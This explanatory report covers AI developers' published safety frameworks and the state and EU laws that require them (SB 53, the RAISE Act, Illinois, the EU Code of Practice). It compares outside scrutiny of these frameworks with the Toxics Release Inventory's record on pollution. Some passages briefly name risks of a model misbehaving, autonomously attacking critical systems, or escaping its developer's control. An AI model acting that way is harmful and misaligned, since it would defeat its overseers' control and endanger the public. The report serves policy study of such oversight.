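# Public and civil-society scrutiny of AI developers' published safety plans

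## What are the published safety plans, and which developers must write them?

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer explains how it will identify, measure and reduce the catastrophic risks of its models, such as the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon or carries out a cyberattack on its own. Companies began to publish these documents voluntarily in 2023. Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their day, to publish a framework and follow it. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in 2027, and the European Union has its own version. None of these laws requires an official to approve a framework before the developer relies on it. Much of the scrutiny comes from outside government, from groups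 that grade the frameworks, watchdogs that compare them with what the companies do, and journalists.

### The parts of a framework

In most frameworks, the developer picks a category of risk, describes the level of ability at which a model would become dangerous in that category, lists the safeguards required at that level, and names the people who decide. The cybersecurity category in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a short example.

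OpenAI set two thresholds for hacking ability. A model counts as "High" if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before releasing such a model, and safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself before using it on a large scale inside the company. A model counts as "Critical" if, given the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems with no human involved, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from only a broad goal. OpenAI had not yet worked out which safeguards would be enough for that level, and its rule was to halt further development until it had.

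OpenAI decides on safeguards without a vote from anyone outside the company. An internal group of its leaders, called the Safety Advisory Group, recommends them, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the upper threshold in its safety framework, and that the model needed stronger safeguards during development and before release. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework.

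### From voluntary pledge to law

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework that September, called the Responsible Scaling Policy. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish their own frameworks. Four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

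According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the remaining eight signatories (01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI) had published no framework. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

All twelve published frameworks described safeguards on release and a procedure for updating the document, but only nine set capability thresholds, and only eight named conditions under which the company would halt development. A company could also change its promises at any time. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them since February 2026.

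California's first attempt at a law, SB 1047, went much further than the companies' own practice. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and imposed duties on operators of computing clusters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and commissioned an expert report, which came out in June 2025 and stressed transparency. He signed SB 53 in September 2025. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these laws by a Washington think tank, finds that, among the states' bills, those that mirrored industry practice passed and more demanding ones failed. In July 2025, legislators had amended SB 53 to require developers to hire an outside evaluator, but they removed that requirement before the final vote. Anthropic supported the bill, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis, while the Silicon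 Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 is a planning mandate, a law that requires firms to write and follow their own risk plans but lets them choose the measures. Scholars call this management-based regulation. To make a factory safer, a legislature can require a particular filter, cap emissions, or require the owner to study the plant's hazards, write a plan and follow it. Requiring a plan makes sense where the firm understands its hazards better than any official does and the technology changes faster than a rulebook could, and both are true of frontier AI. The weakness is that the firm writes the standard by which others will judge it, so a developer can make its plan easier to follow by promising little.

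Whether a developer must write a plan depends on its training compute and its revenue. The statute, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion), including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained or begun to train such a model and whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties and don't have to write a plan.

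A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including risk thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, protection of unreleased models from theft, and the risks of using models inside the company. But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic. On a plain reading, a company that uses no outside assessors could comply by saying so.

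The law also defines the danger narrowly. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or a serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight
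- a model that escapes the control of its developer or user

Critics told CalMatters (2025) that this leaves out disinformation, environmental damage and discrimination.

The law lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. It must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new text with a justification within 30 days. The law sets no standard for the justification. With each new or substantially modified model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can include this summary in a system card, the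 report that most developers already publish with a model.

Other information goes only to the state. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow, so theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts only if it leads to death or injury. Large developers also send Cal OES regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, by default every three months, through a confidential portal. The public cannot obtain any of these reports through a records request. From 2027, Cal OES will produce a yearly report on the incidents, with the details anonymised and combined.

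Employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks are protected from retaliation if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law. The protection covers disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists or watchdog groups. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

A large developer that publishes no framework, breaks its own framework, fails to report an incident or makes a materially false statement about its compliance faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that qualifies. Only the attorney general may sue for the penalty, though an employee can sue over retaliation. A watchdog that finds a breach can do little more than publish its findings or pass them to the attorney general. Watchdogs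 have already alleged breaches of SB 53, and in November 2026 California sued OpenAI over inadequate safeguards.

### The legal document and the voluntary one

SB 53 binds Anthropic and OpenAI to separate frameworks, not to the two best-known ones, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. OpenAI did much the same on 28 May 2026, when it announced a Frontier Governance Framework and described the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

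The pairs overlap but are not identical. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the top tier for cyberattacks repeats the Critical threshold from the *Preparedness Framework* almost word for word, but the section on safeguards omits the instruction to halt development. In that section, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high and allows development to continue where the risk is acceptable. The legal document is broader in other ways. It uses California's figure of 50 deaths, whereas the *Preparedness Framework* covers harm to thousands of people or damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

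Anyone checking whether a company kept a safety promise needs to know which document contains it, because California's penalty for breaking a framework applies to the one the developer wrote to comply with the law. If OpenAI or Anthropic broke a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy, the state would probably need another ground for a penalty, such as a false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

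### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act sets nearly the same requirements for the plan itself as SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the required frameworks and model reports as identical. New York differs in setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to run the law. Developers will send their safety reports there, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The office can also make rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes, and it will share enforcement with the state's attorney general, according to the law firm Davis Polk. An earlier version of the act would have given the attorney general the unredacted plans.

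Levi, Ridgway and colleagues report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that Illinois is the first state to make developers hire an independent auditor every year. The auditors will check whether a company complies with its own standards (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026), so a weak plan could still pass if the company follows it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the start of both the framework and the audit duties, a year after the rest of the law.

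In Europe, the EU AI Act imposes the duties and a Code of Practice spells them out. The Code is voluntary, so a developer may show that it complies with the Act in some other way. The European Commission describes the Code's Safety and Security chapter as a set of practices for managing the risks of the most advanced models. The EU covers more models than the US states do, because its threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. It also covers more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation, and has the strongest powers. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and even recalls among the powers the Commission is due to gain on 2 August 2026.

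| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who receives the plan | Must anyone approve it? | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | No agency in particular; the developer publishes it | No | The framework, with redactions, and a report on each model |
| New York, RAISE Act | Final version signed 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | No | As in California |
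| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, with framework and audits from 2028 | An independent auditor whom the developer hires | No, but the auditor checks compliance every year | The framework |
| EU Code of Practice | AI Act duties since August 2025; enforcement powers due from August 2026 | The European AI Office, part of the Commission | No | A summary |

A federal law could still override all three state laws. The Trump administration has asked Congress for a national framework that would override state AI laws, and a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge them in court.

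### Which companies the laws cover

SB 53 doesn't name the companies it covers, and outsiders can only estimate how much computing power went into a model, so published counts of covered companies differ. The think tank Brookings estimates that the law covers roughly five to eight companies and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also says that no existing model has crossed the computing threshold, which would mean the law covers no company yet. CSIS disagrees, citing estimates from the research group Epoch AI that in May 2026 showed three models above the threshold: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. CSIS therefore counts only two covered companies.

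Two is almost certainly too few, given that Anthropic has published a framework specifically to comply with SB 53. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. Those five and Microsoft make a reasonable working list. Amazon is a possible seventh because it has a framework and ample revenue, but it is unclear whether any of its models has passed 10^26 operations. The legislature seems to have foreseen this difficulty, since it told California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year and to aim for ones that people outside the company can verify.

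The European list differs slightly. An article on the Code at Kris Yotam's wiki, copied from Wikipedia, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI as the American companies that signed in full. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, but the AI Act still applies to it.

### Publicity in place of a regulator

Two kinds of pressure might make these companies write good plans and keep to them. Reputational pressure is the harm a firm expects from customers, staff, investors, neighbours or politicians when somebody publicises its conduct. Regulator review is when a public body that can demand information and impose consequences examines a plan or the firm's compliance with it. SB 53 provides plenty of material for reputational pressure but little regulator review. The emergency office has to read incident reports, and the attorney general can sue after a breach,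 but no agency has the job of reading the frameworks and judging whether they are adequate.

For publicity to do that job instead, outsiders would have to be able to tell, mostly from documents the developer wrote itself, whether a plan is any good and whether the company is following it. A bad verdict would then have to hurt the company enough to change what it does. The best-studied attempt to use disclosure in this way is the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), a public database to which American industrial plants have had to report their toxic releases every year since 1987. It covers thousands of plants, which anyone can rank against one another, while the frontier AI laws cover perhaps seven companies.

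## How did pollution data on thousands of plants become public pressure?

The Toxics Release Inventory began as a minor provision in a law about chemical emergencies. The 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, showed that people living near chemical plants often did not know what the plants used, and so could not prepare for an accident. The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which President Reagan signed on 17 October 1986, required American communities to write emergency procedures. It also created the inventory and required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to publish the figures. Beierle (2003), in *The Benefits and Costs of Environmental Information Disclosure*, writes that the reporting provision passed with little notice and low expectations.

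### What a plant has to report

Under the original rules, as described in Bui and Mayer's *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities* (2003), a plant had to report if it was in manufacturing, had about ten or more full-time workers, and made or used more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical. The list had roughly 300 chemicals at first and more than 600 by the mid-1990s. In 1998 EPA extended the requirement to several other heavily polluting industries, whose figures came out in 2000, according to Moulton, Sanders and Wentland.

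The plant fills in a separate form for each chemical. The form gives the plant's name and address, the chemical, and the pounds released into the air, into water and onto land, along with the amount shipped elsewhere as waste. This law sets no limit on any of these amounts. The largest single entry from Massachusetts for 1987 was for just over a million pounds, and the plant complied with the law by reporting it.

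Companies had until 1 July 1988 to submit their figures for 1987 (Hamilton 2005, *Defining Terms*), and EPA published them in June 1989. Beierle's *Environmental Information Disclosure* counts 22,000 facilities producing around 6 billion pounds of toxic substances in that first release. Bui and Mayer give a far higher total for 1987, 16.3 billion pounds, probably because of later revisions and changes to the list of chemicals. For 1999 they count about 23,000 facilities and 2.3 billion pounds from the industries that had reported from the start.

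The figures for individual plants are also rough. Companies may estimate their releases instead of measuring them, a concession industry won by citing the cost of measurement. Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, found the data "riddled with errors", including wrong addresses, wrong parent companies and totals smaller than the sum of their parts. Government quality surveys covered only about 50 plants, and researchers widely regard the first year's figures as unreliable. The data were also old because EPA took up to 18 months to release them, as Cohen (2001) notes in *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment*.

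### How the figures became rankings

EPA released the first data on 19 June 1989. People could use their local library to search the data in an online National Library of Medicine database, or they could order a free printed copy. *Information Regulation* (Oberholzer-Gee and Mitsunari, 2003) reports that the Philadelphia Inquirer named important polluters in Pennsylvania the day after the release, and that national press lists of the country's "top 100 polluters" included several plants in the Philadelphia region.

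Most people probably learned about the inventory from a newspaper, not from the database. *Information Disclosure Policy*, a study of how states processed the inventory's data, points out that the raw data are massive and take expertise to interpret. Bui and Mayer counted more than 430 reports on the inventory in major newspapers between 1988 and 1995, about one a week, not counting community papers. One of the more detailed reports was a list of "Leaders in Toxic Releases" that the Los Angeles Times printed in its Glendale section in December 1991. It named the substances local plants released, described how exposure could affect readers' health, and gave each plant's name and address.

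Eight days after the first data release, *EPA Hangs Out Dirty Laundry of 19,278 Industrial Polluters* (1989), an issue of the activist newsletter Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, told readers to look up the big plant in their town, write a short "Waste Audit Report" on it, print a few hundred copies and hold a press conference. With the plant on the defensive, they were to ask its manager for a meeting and demand a waste-reduction plan with target dates and regular progress reports. They were also to tell the press to expect another report every spring, when the new federal data arrived.

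The newsletter's most useful advice was to compare plants. Campaigners could search the database for one that made the same product with less waste, then ask why their own plant could not do the same. The reports also listed the companies that hauled the waste, so people living beside an incinerator could trace its customers and lobby them. Greenpeace and the newsletter's publisher wrote a free 76-page manual that explained the whole procedure to local groups.

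How often this worked is less clear. Oberholzer-Gee and Mitsunari report that EPA documented more than 40 cases in which people used right-to-know information to improve environmental quality. That is few compared with 22,000 facilities. EPA was also collecting successes for its own programme, and there is no matching count of failed campaigns.

All of these uses depended on every plant reporting in pounds. A reporter could add up the numbers, sort them and print the top of the list without knowing any chemistry. The list was crude because a pound of arsenic counted the same as a pound of ammonium sulphate, which is far less dangerous in small quantities. In the 1990s EPA tried to add a measure of toxicity to a separate database covering about 625 facilities. According to Beierle, industry and state agencies attacked the measure as unsound science, and EPA dropped it. Cohen points out that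 a firm could also get off the top of the list without reducing pollution, by turning a polluting subsidiary into an outside supplier.

Even so, many corporate environmental managers told Cohen that they watched their competitors' disclosures closely to see who the leaders and laggards were and where their own company stood.

### Did investors care?

Economists have used event studies to test investors' reaction. An event study estimates how much a piece of news changed a company's value. McWilliams and Siegel (1997) explain that a share price should reflect all the cash that investors expect the company to earn in future, given everything relevant they know. If news changes those expectations, the price should move as soon as the news is out. The researcher needs only the companies' names, the date of the news and the share prices.

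Prices move every day for other reasons, so the researcher first works out what the share would have done without the news. Past trading shows how closely the share follows the market as a whole, and from that relationship and the market's movement on the day comes a predicted return. The abnormal return is the difference:

abnormal return = actual return − predicted return

If a firm is worth $1.5 billion and its shares fall 0.5 per cent on the day of the news, when the market's movement implied a rise of 0.1 per cent, the abnormal return is −0.5 − 0.1 = −0.6 per cent, or a loss of $9 million. A single firm's figure means little, because a lawsuit or a lost contract could have moved the price on the same day, so researchers average the abnormal returns of many firms, hoping that unrelated news cancels out.

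In *Pollution as News*, Hamilton (1995) applied the method to the first release in June 1989, using the publicly traded companies that had reported to the inventory. These companies accounted for nearly three quarters of the pollution in it. On the day the figures came out, their shares had a statistically significant negative abnormal return, and the average company lost $4.1 million in value. For the $1.5 billion firm in the example, that would be a fall of about 0.27 per cent, too small to notice by watching that one share.

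Hamilton also found that print journalists were more likely to write about a company's releases when the company reported higher air emissions or more waste shipped off site. This is better evidence of pressure than a count of articles, which would not show whether companies that reported more pollution got more coverage.

The share-price result is less secure. Bui noticed that all the companies in these studies had their event on the same day, when EPA published the data. The usual statistics assume that companies' abnormal returns are independent, which is reasonable when the events fall on different dates. But if the price of oil had jumped that day, hundreds of industrial companies would have moved together, and a researcher would have counted one piece of news about oil as hundreds of pieces of evidence about pollution. The average loss might still be right, but the researcher would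 be too confident that it was not due to chance. When Bui corrected for this among petroleum companies, almost no significant abnormal returns remained, and companies that reported to the inventory looked much like those that did not. However, petroleum is a single industry with few companies, so the test could easily miss a small effect.

Studying several releases helps because a coincidence of timing is unlikely to recur every year. Ananthanarayanan, an economist at Rutgers University, pooled seven annual releases and found significant negative returns overall, but not for individual releases.

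In *Toxics Release Information*, Khanna, Quimio and Bojilova (1998) followed companies in the chemical industry, which reports more toxic releases than any other, through successive years of data. They argued that investors can learn little from a single year's figure, but that after several years they can compare a company with its own past and with its competitors. The study found significant negative stock returns around the repeated announcements, with particularly large losses for companies whose performance had worsened relative to others. Companies that investors had punished later reported lower releases on site, but they also sent more waste elsewhere, so some of the apparent improvement came from moving waste off site.

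Investors reacted differently across industries. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013) compared three highly polluting industries and found that chemical companies lost value when their emissions rose but gained nothing when they cut them.

On balance, investors probably did react slightly, and more to a bad trend than to a bad number. An investor who sells after seeing a large release may expect customers to leave, which would be reputational pressure, or may expect fines, clean-up costs or new regulation. Cohen reviewed studies of other bad environmental news, such as oil spills and prosecutions, and several found no loss beyond the penalties and costs that investors could foresee. If the same is true of the inventory, part of the apparent market pressure on polluters comes from investors predicting what regulators will do.

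### Did the neighbours?

The law's supporters had put more hope in the people who lived near the plants. Bui and Mayer used house prices in Massachusetts to test whether those people valued the information. If buyers learned that a neighbourhood was dirtier than they had thought, they should have offered less for houses there, and they should have offered more as the local plants cleaned up.

Bui and Mayer compared each area with itself over time rather than comparing clean neighbourhoods with dirty ones, since houses near factories may be cheap for reasons other than pollution, such as bad construction or poor schools. They used price indexes for 247 ZIP codes, built from more than 135,000 pairs of sales in which the same house had sold twice. In 137 of those ZIP codes, at least one plant had reported releases for 1987.

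The first release of data had no significant effect on house prices, and neither did later cuts in pollution. Buyers had large cuts to respond to, as reported releases in the state fell by about 70 per cent between 1987 and 1992, from 50 million pounds to 15 million. Even for a very large local cut, the estimates rule out an associated price rise of more than half a per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. There was also no significant effect when the analysis covered only cancer-causing chemicals or only the most noxious air emissions.

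Bui and Mayer found no sign that house prices had already adjusted because people knew about the pollution or expected the cuts. Prices did not respond even to the part of each change that residents could not have predicted, and they did not move ahead of the announcements. The result was the same in places where many people read a newspaper, which counts against the explanation that people had not heard the news. Plants also did not make larger cuts in areas with more graduates or more registered voters, where one would expect residents to organise most easily. Cohen, however, cites a study in which states with more members of environmental organisations saw larger reductions.

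Studies that look closer to the plants have found more of an effect on house prices. Oberholzer-Gee and Mitsunari examined 40,863 house sales in the Philadelphia region from the year before and the year after the first data release, and added up the air pollution within successive quarter-mile rings around each house. Prices fell after the release, which suggests that buyers had underestimated the pollution. The effect was local, with no sign of it more than a mile from a plant or, oddly, right beside one. The finding may be fragile, because Bui and Mayer describe a 2002 version of the study in which prices nearest the plants, if anything, rose a little.

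More industries joined the inventory in 1998, which gave researchers a second chance to study how people respond to new pollution data. Contrary to the earlier results, Sanders found that the extra data led households to revise their beliefs about local pollution. Moulton and colleagues found effects on house prices within a few miles of the most toxic plants. A ZIP code may be too large an area to show this kind of reaction.

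Even a clear fall in house prices would not have put much pressure on a plant, because homeowners bear the loss. Bui and Mayer point out that a manufacturer might even gain, since cheaper land makes it easier to expand. Neighbours can hurt a plant only by acting together, for instance by opposing its next permit, and most of them lack the time and organisation to do so. Beierle concludes that local groups generally had to join state or national networks to have any effect, as the people who designed the waste-audit campaign had advised from the start.

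### The plans stayed mostly private

In 1990, a campaigner could find out how many pounds of a chemical the local plant released, but usually could not read the plant's plan for reducing those releases. SB 53, by contrast, requires frontier AI developers to publish their safety plans on their websites, but it does not require a common measure of danger, comparable to pounds released, that a newspaper could add up and rank.

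Massachusetts is the clearest case, because it has had a planning requirement alongside the inventory since 1989. Under its Toxics Use Reduction Act, a company that uses large quantities of listed chemicals must study how it could use less of them and list the changes it intends to make, with a schedule and the expected costs and savings. *Section 11* of the act, on the Massachusetts Legislature's website, requires the company to keep this plan on the premises and show it there to the state's environmental department, MassDEP, on request. A state-certified planner must approve the plan, but can be one of the company's own employees. MassDEP confirms that the company need not submit the plan itself, only a summary, which the public can read. Beierle describes a similar arrangement in New Jersey, where companies kept much of their planning information to themselves or shared it only with the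 government.

In Massachusetts, *Section 18* lets any ten people living within ten miles of a plant petition the department to examine the plant's full plan and the data behind it. The department must then decide whether the plan meets the state's standards and report its decision to the petitioners, who still don't get to read the plan themselves. SB 53 gives outsiders no right to petition for such a review.

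Plans for chemical accidents were much more open at first than they later became. A 1990 amendment to the Clean Air Act required plants holding dangerous chemicals to set up an accident prevention programme and send EPA a summary, called a risk management plan, by June 1999. More than 15,000 facilities had to disclose one. Each plan included a worst-case analysis of how far a toxic cloud could spread, and some of the clouds could cover areas with more than a million inhabitants. EPA wanted to put everything on the internet, but the FBI and other security agencies objected that terrorists anywhere in the world could use the analyses to choose a target.

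Congress largely sided with the security agencies in the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act*, which became law on 5 August 1999. According to EPA's fact sheet (1999), the act exempted the worst-case analyses from freedom-of-information requests for at least a year and set criminal penalties of up to $1 million for unauthorised disclosure. Companies had to hold a public meeting and summarise the analyses, though small businesses could post a notice instead.

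The permanent rules followed in August 2000. EPA and the Justice Department had concluded that public access would encourage plants to reduce the risk of accidents, but that an online database would raise the risk of an attack. They decided to provide paper copies in federal reading rooms, and the government set up 55 of these by EPA's count. Visitors were to bring photo identification, according to EPA's fact sheet on the new rules (2000). They could look up ten facilities a month anywhere in the country, plus any that threatened the area where they lived or worked, and could take notes by hand but not make copies. Less sensitive parts of the plans, such as a plant's accident history and its steps to prevent another accident, stayed online until EPA took them down after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

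Nobody could compile a national list of the most dangerous plants by copying out records by hand for ten plants a month. Beierle argues that the restrictions largely cut off the data from the campaign groups and newspapers that had publicized the release figures. Local people could still ask their emergency planning committee about a nearby plant, but most committees reported that nobody had ever asked.

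## Did that pressure cut pollution by itself, or did regulators do the work?

Investors and neighbours reacted only mildly to the inventory, yet reported releases fell quickly. Fung and O'Rourke, in *Reinventing Environmental Regulation from the Grassroots Up*, put the fall at more than 45 per cent, or 1.3 billion pounds, between 1988 and 1995. An environmental manager at Dow Chemical said that mandatory disclosure had done more than all other legislation combined to make companies cut emissions voluntarily. If the manager was right, publicity had outperformed regulation, and the programme cost EPA only about $23 million a year.

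Toxic releases fell by an average of about 8 per cent a year. Nobody tracked them nationally before 1987, so nobody knows whether they were already falling at that rate before the publicity began. The law also applied to every manufacturing plant above its size thresholds from the same year, leaving no similar plants outside it for comparison. Bui and Helgeson (2007), in *Disclosure as a Regulatory Instrument for the Environment*, write that the best one can hope for is indirect evidence.

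Other policies also changed in those years. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and measures against ordinary air pollution can reduce toxic releases too. By 2004, about 35 states had passed their own right-to-know laws, and some had set numerical targets for cutting releases. From 1991, EPA invited more than 7,500 companies to join the 33/50 programme, a voluntary scheme to cut releases of 17 chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. According to Innes and Sam (2008), one study credited the programme with significant reductions, but a later study argued that the effect disappeared after accounting for trends over time.

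### Reductions on paper

Some of the reported fall was not real. Harrison and Antweiler (1999), in *Environmental Regulation vs. Environmental Information*, cite a study by Natan and Miller which found that more than half of the reported reductions in "production-related waste" existed only on paper. A plant could, for example, reclassify a waste stream so that it no longer had to be reported. Production-related waste is a broader category than releases because it includes waste that a plant treats or recycles, so the finding doesn't mean that half of the 45 per cent was fictitious. But an EPA study from the early 1990s, which Harrison and Antweiler also cite, found that two of the three most common reasons for lower figures were lower production and a change in estimation method, while the third was an actual reduction at source.

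Deliberate cheating is a less obvious explanation for the trend, because a plant that wanted to look clean could have understated its releases from the first year. That would have lowered its figures without making them fall over time. Harrison and Antweiler think innocent error explains the trend more easily. If a plant's early estimates were too high and it later switched to better measurements, its reported releases would drop even if nothing had changed in the factory.

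EPA did little to catch either problem. Fung and O'Rourke report that it inspected about 3 per cent of firms a year, and they quote an estimate that a third of the firms covered, roughly 7,000, failed to file. Between 1988 and 1995 the agency issued 1,179 complaints and proposed about $70 million in penalties, almost all for failing to report, so a company that filed a wrong number ran very little risk of a penalty. Missing reports can also make the overall fall in pollution look smaller than it was, because a plant that starts filing late adds to the later totals.

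### The evidence for disclosure

The best-known evidence that publicity caused real cuts comes from the stock market. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that, among companies that reported to the inventory, those whose share prices fell most on the day of the data release went on to cut their emissions more than others in the same industry.

This gives some support to Hamilton's finding that polluters lost value on the day, since random noise in share prices would not predict which companies later cleaned up. It is less clear that the loss caused the clean-up. The companies that lost value may have been unusually dirty, and dirty plants often have cheaper ways to cut pollution. Or the companies may have been responding to regulators whose actions investors had foreseen.

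Four years later, Cohen had no doubt that the inventory had changed companies' behaviour, but he wrote that nobody fully understood how and that its success might not carry over to other disclosure schemes. He compared disclosure to a fee on emissions. Both give a company a reason to pollute less, but neither guarantees a particular reduction, and disclosure might achieve none.

Companies with publicly traded shares don't seem to have cleaned up faster than other companies, as they should have if shareholders were the main source of pressure. Bui and Helgeson found that circuit-board plants with publicly traded owners were dirtier than privately owned ones and reduced their releases no faster. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel studied thousands of plants after EPA added hundreds of chemicals to the reporting list, and found that plants owned by private firms improved faster, as did smaller plants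 and those close to their company's headquarters. Shareholder pressure therefore probably doesn't explain most of the fall in pollution, although managers could still have cared about their neighbours or their own reputations.

Fung and O'Rourke offer a broader explanation, which they call "populist maxi-min regulation" or environmental blacklisting. The companies at the top of the published lists of polluters clean up, and others clean up early to avoid taking their place. The next year's data put new companies at the top, so the pressure continues without anyone having to decide how much pollution is acceptable.

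Some companies promised cuts under public pressure or in anticipation of it. Just before EPA published the first inventory figures, Monsanto promised to cut its releases by 90 per cent over three years, and its vice chairman admitted that the company knew the public would not like the numbers. In Colorado, citizens and local officials pressed Syntex Chemicals, Boulder County's largest emitter of toxic air pollution, to agree to halve its emissions by 1994. In one survey of citizen groups, 85 per cent said they used the data to put pressure on plants, and 58 per cent said the plants they targeted eventually took steps to reduce pollution at source. These were the campaigners' own accounts, but industry also seems to have thought that disclosure mattered. The Chemical Manufacturers' Association opposed the inventory at almost every stage and sued EPA in 1994 for expanding the list of chemicals.

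The comparison with regulation is weaker. Fung and O'Rourke compare the 45 per cent fall with industrial emissions of the main Clean Air Act pollutants, which barely fell between 1988 and 1995. Industrial emissions of carbon monoxide and volatile organic compounds rose by about 5 per cent. But the Clean Air Act had achieved its major improvements in earlier years, and its pollutants may be harder to avoid because many come from burning fuel. Regulators also limited some of the chemicals on the inventory's list, so other laws may have required some of the cuts attributed to disclosure. Fung and O'Rourke acknowledge most of these problems and call their evidence tentative.

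Several of their success stories also involved regulators. After campaigners identified the art-supplies maker Ulano as the top industrial source of toxic air pollution in New York City, the state's environmental department forced it to use a new incinerator, which cut its toluene emissions by about 95 per cent. Louisiana ranked third in the country for toxic emissions in 1989, and its legislature responded with a law that aimed to halve them by 1994 and provided for emissions standards and technical controls. By 1995 the state had cut its releases by more than half. Publicity prompted action in both states, but each state had the power to require the cuts.

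### American plants under different rules

All refineries had to report to the same inventory, but some states and counties regulated them more strictly than others. Bui used those differences to separate the effect of regulation from that of disclosure. Refineries suit this kind of study because crude oil makes up over 90 per cent of their inputs, so they can't easily switch from a listed chemical to an unlisted one. Bui matched their reports for 1987 to 1995 with confidential census records of what each plant used and produced.

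The average refinery released about 940,000 pounds a year, and annual releases fell by more than 384,000 pounds per plant over the period. They fell even as the industry's output rose from 14.6 million to 16 million barrels a day. Refineries also reported smaller releases of several toxic inputs while using more of them. Better estimates of releases could produce the same pattern, but cleaner refineries were slightly less productive, as one would expect if they had paid for real improvements.

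To compare refineries of different sizes, Bui divided each plant's annual releases by its daily capacity. The average was about 8.7 pounds for each barrel a day that a refinery could process. Bui then compared three groups of states:

- In states that added nothing to the federal inventory, refineries faced disclosure alone.
- Some states added programmes such as extra reporting, education or technical help, but set no target. Refineries there were no cleaner than in the first group, after allowing for how dirty they had been at the start.
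- Other states set a target for cutting toxic releases, ranging from 10 to 70 per cent. Refineries there released 7.7 pounds less per barrel of daily capacity than those in the first group.

The difference was even larger, at 10 to 14 pounds, when Bui counted only the years after a state had adopted its target. Bui estimated that moving an average refinery from the first group of states to the third would cut its releases relative to capacity by 86 per cent. That figure is probably too high. Refineries in the states with targets had more room to improve because they started out much dirtier, releasing 53 pounds per barrel of daily capacity, compared with 32 in the states with no extra rules. Bui adjusted for the starting level, but the adjustment may not have fully accounted for this difference.

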